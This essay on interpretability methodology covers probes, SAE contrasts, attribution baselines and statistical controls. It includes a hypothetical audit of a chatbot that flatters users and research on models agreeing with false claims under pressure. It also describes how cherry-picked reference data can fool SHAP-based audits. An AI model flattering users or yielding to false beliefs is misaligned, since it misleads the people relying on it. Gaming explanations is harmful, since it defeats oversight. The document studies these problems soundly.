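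How far ahead a signal can be found also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's activations contain about later tokens. For sequences from a formal grammar, they contained steadily less information about tokens further ahead. When the model had to find a path through a network, its activations before the first step contained comparatively more information about later steps.

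### Looking for the path not taken

It is harder still to show that a model represented an option it rejected, because that option never appears in the output. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) sets five requirements for such a claim. The researcher needs a precise target and a measurement taken before the output. The signal must change when the rejected option changes, and controls must rule out that the probe is predicting the target from the prompt, the choice or the list of candidates. The probe must also detect something the model is known to represent. Researchers can then draw different conclusions from four comparisons.

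| Comparison | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Changes the rejected path and keeps the choice and other properties as constant as possible | The signal follows that path |
| K2 | Compares the probe with decoders that see only the prompt, the choice or the candidates | Those simpler routes don't explain the signal |
| K3 | Varies how much search the task requires and tracks the activations | The activations fit a particular kind of computation |
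| K4 | Alters the suspected representation | It contributes to the choice |

Sion tested only K1 and K2. Gemma 4 31B read descriptions of small networks in which actions A and B led along separate paths to rewards, and it answered with one letter. The probe read the activations just before the answer and had to identify the second state on the rejected path from six candidates. It identified the correct state in both networks of a related pair in 2.0% of 293 pairs, slightly below the 2.8% expected from random guessing. A decoder that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, did so in 19.5%.

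The failure is weak evidence about the model because the probe was faulty. The probe represented each candidate by the standard input values for its name, and it couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt gave explicitly. Sion then used the model's activations from when it read each name, and the score for the rejected path rose to about 69% on development data.

That success was also misleading. Only two states were two steps from the start, one on each path, so anyone who knew the state on the chosen path could identify the other by elimination. A decoder that did this scored 82%, which means the probe might have been reading only the chosen path.

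In the repaired version, the rejected path split into two branches, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The branches swapped roles between the two networks in each pair, while the candidates and the model's choice stayed the same. Sion also placed the changed lines late in the prompt, so that the activations for the candidate names were identical in both networks. A decoder that used only the choice and those activations would have to give the same answer for both networks and would be right for only one, so its accuracy could not exceed 50%.

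Sion also had to correct the statistics. Sion had first counted a pair as a success only when both answers were right, and assumed this would happen 25% of the time by chance. But a decoder may tend to give opposite answers in the two networks without any information about which is which. Since the correct answers are also opposite, it would get both right half the time and both wrong half the time, so its success rate for pairs would be 50%. Sion therefore switched to accuracy in single networks, where chance is 50% either way.

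The first attempt with the new design was inconclusive, because the probe identified a known state on the chosen path only 40% of the time, half the required rate. With more training data and a different layer, it reached 89%. It then also identified, with 76% accuracy, how the chosen path continued. Its accuracy for the rejected path was 52.1%, which is compatible with chance. The probe could have missed a small effect, and the activations may contain information in a form it can't read.

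When the changed lines came early in the prompt, accuracy for the rejected path rose to 70%. The activations for the candidate names could now differ between the two networks, so they might have supplied the answer. A decoder using only those activations scored 45%, which suggests that the probe also relied on the activation just before the answer. Sion ran that check after seeing the result and treats it as exploratory.

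## Choosing a contrast that fits the question

Sion had to redesign the comparison several times before the probe's accuracy indicated anything about the rejected path. A researcher can avoid some of that work by first writing down the question, then looking for two groups that differ in the property being studied and in little else. The table gives such a pair of groups for each of five common questions.

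| Question | Groups | Score | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What marks this state? | Moments in the state; similar moments outside it | Cohen's d, or KL divergence if the spread may change | Try a second reference group |
| What precedes entry? | Moments outside the state that soon lead into it; moments outside that don't | The same, measured before entry | Vary the horizon and count the switches |
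| What prolongs it? | Moments in the state that soon lead out; moments in the state that don't | The same, measured before exit | Compare moments equally long after entry |
| Why this output and not that one? | One input with two possible outputs | Attribution of the difference between the outputs' scores | Change the factor and see whether the preference shifts |
| What did training change? | The same texts, read by the model before and after training | Change in each factor's value | Compare with texts that should be unaffected |

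The check for the third question addresses the effect of time elapsed in the conversation. If most episodes last about ten turns, the moments shortly before an episode ends come mostly from turns eight to ten. Any factor that grows with the length of the conversation will then rank highly, whether or not it helps to end the episode.

The check for the fourth question has to involve both outputs. To test an explanation of "Why sports car and not convertible?", Elisha and colleagues black out the highlighted pixels in steps of 10% and track the gap between the two classes' probabilities. For "Why sports car and not other cars?", they track how much the probability of "sports car" falls and how much the probabilities of the other cars rise. Blacking out the wheels might make "sports car" much less likely without changing its lead over "convertible", since both have wheels.

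### An audit of a chatbot that flatters

The following audit and its numbers are hypothetical. A company's chat model sometimes flatters people who show it their writing, and a researcher wants to know why. She uses the same SAE, with 16,384 latents, throughout.

The researcher first has to decide what counts as flattery. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied two behaviours that people often call sycophancy: agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user. They computed difference-of-means directions for both, and for agreeing with a true claim, using arithmetic and simple facts that the model demonstrably knew. The two agreement directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers of Qwen3-30B, but only about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 throughout. If the researcher labelled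 both praise and false agreement as flattery, her top latent would depend on how much of each her examples contained, so she labels only praise that the writing doesn't deserve.

To compare flattering replies with plain ones, she samples 20 replies to each of 500 prompts and finds 200 prompts that produced both kinds. She takes one reply of each kind from each of these prompts and averages every latent over the reply's tokens, leaving out the prompt's tokens because their activations are the same for both replies. The top latent responds to adjectives such as "brilliant".

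This latent could help detect flattery as the model writes it. It would not show what led the model to flatter, because the model may already have written the praise when the latent becomes active. The latent may also not be specific to flattery, so she tests it on birthday cards and quoted rave reviews too. Vennemeyer and colleagues used look-alikes for the same reason. They counted "perfectly adequate" as neutral despite its wording, and "terribly effective" as praise.

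**The turns before flattery begins.** Next she takes 40 long conversations in which flattery appears and marks the three replies before the first flattering one. She matches each with a reply from another conversation on the same subject, at the same turn, with no flattery in the next three turns. She leaves out the last three turns of every conversation because fewer than three turns follow them. The top latent now responds to personal disclosures, such as a user's remark that a poem is about a parent who died.

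This would show that flattery is more likely to follow when the latent is active, but not that the latent causes the flattery, because the disclosure stays in the conversation and could affect the model in other ways. It also could not explain flattery in a model's first reply, because there are no earlier replies to examine.

**Before and after fine-tuning.** Finally, she gives the same transcripts to the model as it was before its last round of fine-tuning and as it is now. The latent that changed most responds to bulleted lists. Fine-tuning evidently changed how the model handles formatting, which may have nothing to do with flattery. She therefore subtracts the change on neutral texts:

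extra change = (after − before, on texts that invite flattery) − (after − before, on neutral texts)

The list latent rose by 1.2 standard deviations on both kinds of text, so its extra change is 0. A latent for emotional warmth rose by 0.9 on texts that invite flattery and by 0.2 on neutral ones, so its extra change is 0.7 and it ranks first. This would show that training raised the warmth latent more where flattery is likely, but the model might flatter just as much without that latent. The SAE could also fit one version of the model better than the other, so she checks that it reconstructs the activations of both equally well.

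She now has three top latents, and they don't contradict one another. The company could use the first in a detector and the second in an early-warning system. The third is a reason to check the fine-tuning data for unusually warm replies.

### Ruling out other differences

The researcher can't yet say that the labels alone changed the top latent, because her first contrast used single replies and her second used long conversations. To find out, she should label one set of replies twice, once by whether each reply flatters and once by whether flattery follows soon after. MOSAIC's RNA experiment lacked this control, and its measurements changed along with the labels. Nguyen's reordered rankings are easier to interpret because Nguyen kept the model, method and prompts fixed while changing one part of the question at a time.

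Matching the negative examples removes unwanted differences, but it can also remove the difference the researcher is looking for. If she paired conversations by whether the user had disclosed something personal, the disclosure latent would score close to zero. She would then be asking what precedes flattery when disclosure is held constant. That may be a good question, but it is narrower, so a report should list everything the groups were matched on.

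Using a second reference group shows how much the result depends on the first. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) explains a linear model with SHAP, using two sets of background data as the reference. One contains only zeros and the other has 100 random points between 0 and 10, and the scores are very different. If a model adds up its inputs, an input of 3 scores 3 against the zeros but about −2 against the random points, which average about 5. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) points out that readers need access to the background data to interpret such scores usefully. In the audit, the researcher could compare flattering replies with critical ones as well as plain ones. A latent that ranks highly in both comparisons is less likely to reflect a peculiarity of the plain replies.

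For the second contrast, she should also try horizons of one and six turns. In the double well, doubling the horizon put well depth ahead of barrier height. If the disclosure latent ranks first only at one turn, it will give the company little warning.

### Ruling out chance

The second contrast has 120 marked replies but only 40 points where flattery begins. Replies from the same conversation resemble one another, so 40 is the safer estimate of the number of independent examples. With n independent examples in each group, the standard error of a small d is about √(2/n), which is 0.13 for n = 120 and 0.22 for n = 40.

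The difference matters more when a researcher searches thousands of latents for the highest score. If all 16,384 latents were independent, normally distributed and unrelated to flattery, the highest d would typically be about 0.97 with 40 examples per group. Someone who treated all 120 replies as independent would expect only 0.54 and could mistake a score of 0.9 for a discovery.

In recordings of physical systems, the number of frames can overstate the amount of evidence even more. Successive values of the slowly drifting factor described earlier have a correlation φ of 0.95. For estimating its mean, n frames are worth about n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones, so 1,000 frames are worth about 26.

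Real latents are neither independent nor normally distributed, so a block permutation test is more reliable than these formulas. The researcher keeps each conversation whole and swaps the labels within randomly chosen pairs of conversations. She recomputes every score, records the highest, and repeats this 1,000 times. If her real top score exceeds at least 990 of those maxima, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test can't make up for too few switches. Five pairs allow only 32 arrangements of the labels, and each has a mirror image with the same absolute scores, so even a perfect result would arise by chance 1 time in 16.

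Vennemeyer and colleagues used a simpler version of this control, comparing their directions with a baseline from random labels. Fan and colleagues propose two checks for new scientific data. One is block permutation, and the other is refitting the model on different blocks to see whether the top latent still influences the same variables. They present both as ways to catch failures rather than certify success, and they report no results from either.

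Results on the double-well data show why refits should vary the size of the model. Support recovery fell from 0.978 with 12 latents to 0.733 with 16 or 20. Some of the surplus latents had a high d but influenced all the variables almost equally, so nobody could say what they represented. Fan and colleagues recommend skipping a latent if its three most influenced variables together receive little more than an even share of its influence, which is 10% for three of 30 variables.

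The top factor alone may not show how stable a ranking is, so it also helps to report how much the top of the list overlaps between contrasts or refits, along with the overlap expected by chance. Two random lists of k factors out of N share k²/N on average. For lists of 100 out of 16,384, that is less than one latent, so an overlap of 30 would be far above chance. For lists of three out of four, it is 2.25, or 75%. This makes the 86% overlap that Fan and colleagues found between rankings by Cohen's d and by KL divergence weaker evidence of agreement. Some of those runs came from the RNA model, which has only four latents, so any two of its top-three lists must share at least two.

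A list can also show that two factors are related. In the tokamak simulation, MOSAIC assigned two measurements of the same instability to separate latents, one with a d of 2.08 and the other with a d of 0.24. Someone who kept only the top latent would have missed part of what that instability affects.

### Testing a cause

None of these checks shows that a factor causes anything. To test that, the researcher has to change the factor. She could suppress the disclosure latent in the turns before flattery usually begins, let the conversations continue, and count how many become flattering. She should do the same with randomly chosen latents of similar activity, because any disturbance might make the model less effusive. She should also measure other behaviours, since a model that becomes less helpful overall may also flatter less.

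Vennemeyer and colleagues measured the side effects of steering. In Qwen3-30B, steering with the false-agreement direction changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0. In Llama 3.1 8B, the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. The directions are therefore quite selective, though less so in some models.

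The direction for false agreement is harder to interpret. A reply that agrees with a false claim is also false, so the direction may partly represent falsehood. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how it relates to honesty. False replies that disagree with the user would be a useful control.

They also tested conversations in which a user keeps pressing a false belief for several turns. Steering with a direction for false agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. But the two directions increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10, so the evidence for selectivity depends on the measure. The evidence for praise is more limited because the researchers had added the praise to the training replies themselves and had no benchmark of naturally occurring praise.

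### A healthy version of the same scan

A doctor reading a scan usually wants to know what makes it look diseased rather than healthy. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, argue that the usual baselines for Integrated Gradients are suited to a different question. In manometry, which records pressure in the oesophagus, a disease can appear as an absence of pressure waves. An all-zero baseline misses this absence for the same reason that a black baseline misses black pixels.

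They propose that a baseline should be a plausible scan that closely resembles the patient's own but gives the classifier little evidence of the disease. They generate this healthy version with either a VAE or a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise in steps. The table shows the share of credit that fell outside the area annotated as diseased, so lower is better.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
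|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred copy of the scan | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| 50 scans labelled normal | 82% | 92% | 74% |
| Healthy version (VAE) | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Healthy version (diffusion) | 75% | 85% | 60% |

A healthy version of the same scan worked better as a baseline than a collection of other normal scans, which differ from the patient's in anatomy as well as health. This is good evidence for matching the baseline to the patient. The gain was small for chest X-rays, where blurring the scan did about as well. Even with the best baseline, most of the credit fell outside the annotated area.

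The measure also assumes that the classifier should be using that area. Suppose a hospital's lung clinic stamps a letter on its X-rays, and the classifier has learned to associate the letter with disease. If the generated healthy scan keeps the letter, the letter gets no credit, and the explanation fails to show that the classifier relies on it. That may be fine for a doctor asking what looks diseased in this patient, but an engineer looking for shortcuts needs a baseline without the letter.

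Geiger and colleagues tried to test the explanations against the classifier by replacing pixels in order of credit and tracking the drop in its confidence. As a control, they took the explanation from the all-zero baseline and deleted all credit outside the annotated area. If the test measured medical relevance, this edited version should have scored well, but it didn't on any of the three datasets. The classifier may use information outside the annotated area, or the altered scans may disrupt its predictions. They couldn't tell which was the cause, so they did not use the test to judge the baselines. Their results therefore show better agreement with medical annotations, but leave open whether the explanations describe the classifier more accurately.

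### More than two groups

Many systems have more than two states, so someone has to decide which pairs to compare. Depending on the question, Fan and colleagues recommend either comparing each state with a common reference, such as normal operation, or comparing two particular states directly.

The two options can give different top factors, just as French differed from English in one way and from German in another. In a factory, a factor that rises during every fault would suit a general alarm, but a repair crew couldn't use it to identify which fault had occurred.

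Eight states can be compared directly in 28 pairs, or in seven if one state serves as a common reference. MOSAIC retrains for each set of labels, and a training run on the double-well data takes one to two hours. With five runs per comparison, all 28 pairs would take 140 to 280 hours, while the seven comparisons against a reference would take 35 to 70.

Fan and colleagues ran a preliminary trial with eight clearly separated regimes. In some of the comparisons with a reference, the top latent influenced a compact and correct set of variables, but in others its influence was diffuse or pointed to the wrong set. They suspect that no single setting for how strongly to concentrate influence suits every comparison, and they leave a joint analysis of many regimes to future work. They give no figures for this trial, so it is mainly a warning that success with two groups may not carry over to eight.

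The researcher auditing flattery could face the same choice if she added false agreement and excessive sympathy to her study. Plain replies would be a sensible common reference for all three behaviours, but a latent for general eagerness to please might then rank first for each. She would need to compare the behaviours directly with each other to find what distinguishes them.

### Choosing a convenient contrast

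An analyst who can choose the contrast can keep trying new ones until the answer is convenient. Suppose ten factors are equally likely to rank first in any comparison, and a company hopes that one particular harmless factor will. That factor has a 10% chance of ranking first in a single comparison, but across ten independent comparisons, its chance of ranking first at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

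Selective choices can greatly change an explanation. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, found that a hand-picked reference sample could reduce the apparent importance of a sensitive feature, such as gender, by up to 90%. According to *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), an analyst can also manipulate a feature's reported importance by changing how it is encoded. *X Hacking* (2024) likens selective explanation to p-hacking, in which scientists try many analyses and report only those with a significant result. It also notes that choices made after seeing the data are risky even when nobody intends to mislead.

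One remedy is for the flattery researcher to fix the contrast before looking at any scores. She would write down her question, the rules for labelling and matching, the horizon, the score and the planned steering test. She could explore freely on half of the conversations, then run the chosen contrast once on the other half.

A plan made too early can also commit a researcher to a bad comparison. Sion's first workable probe could have succeeded by elimination, so keeping that design for consistency would have been a mistake. A researcher who changes the plan should record the change and treat the new result as exploratory until fresh data confirm it.

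The other remedy is to report every contrast tried, including any with uninteresting or inconvenient results. This takes little extra work when the model and its factors stay fixed, because each new contrast requires only another ranking. Readers can then see whether a top factor came first in nine comparisons out of ten or in only one. They still have to trust that the list is complete, and ten nearly identical contrasts would make a result look more robust than it is. In an audit whose outcome matters, it would be safer for the auditor to choose the reference data than to accept the developer's.

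The manipulation studies show that the problem is real, but not that advance plans or full reporting would solve it. The case for both remedies rests largely on an analogy with statistics. Researchers could test advance plans directly by giving several teams the same model and question and having half of them fix their contrast in advance. If the plans help, steering with those teams' top factors should have the expected effect on new data more often than steering with the other teams' factors.
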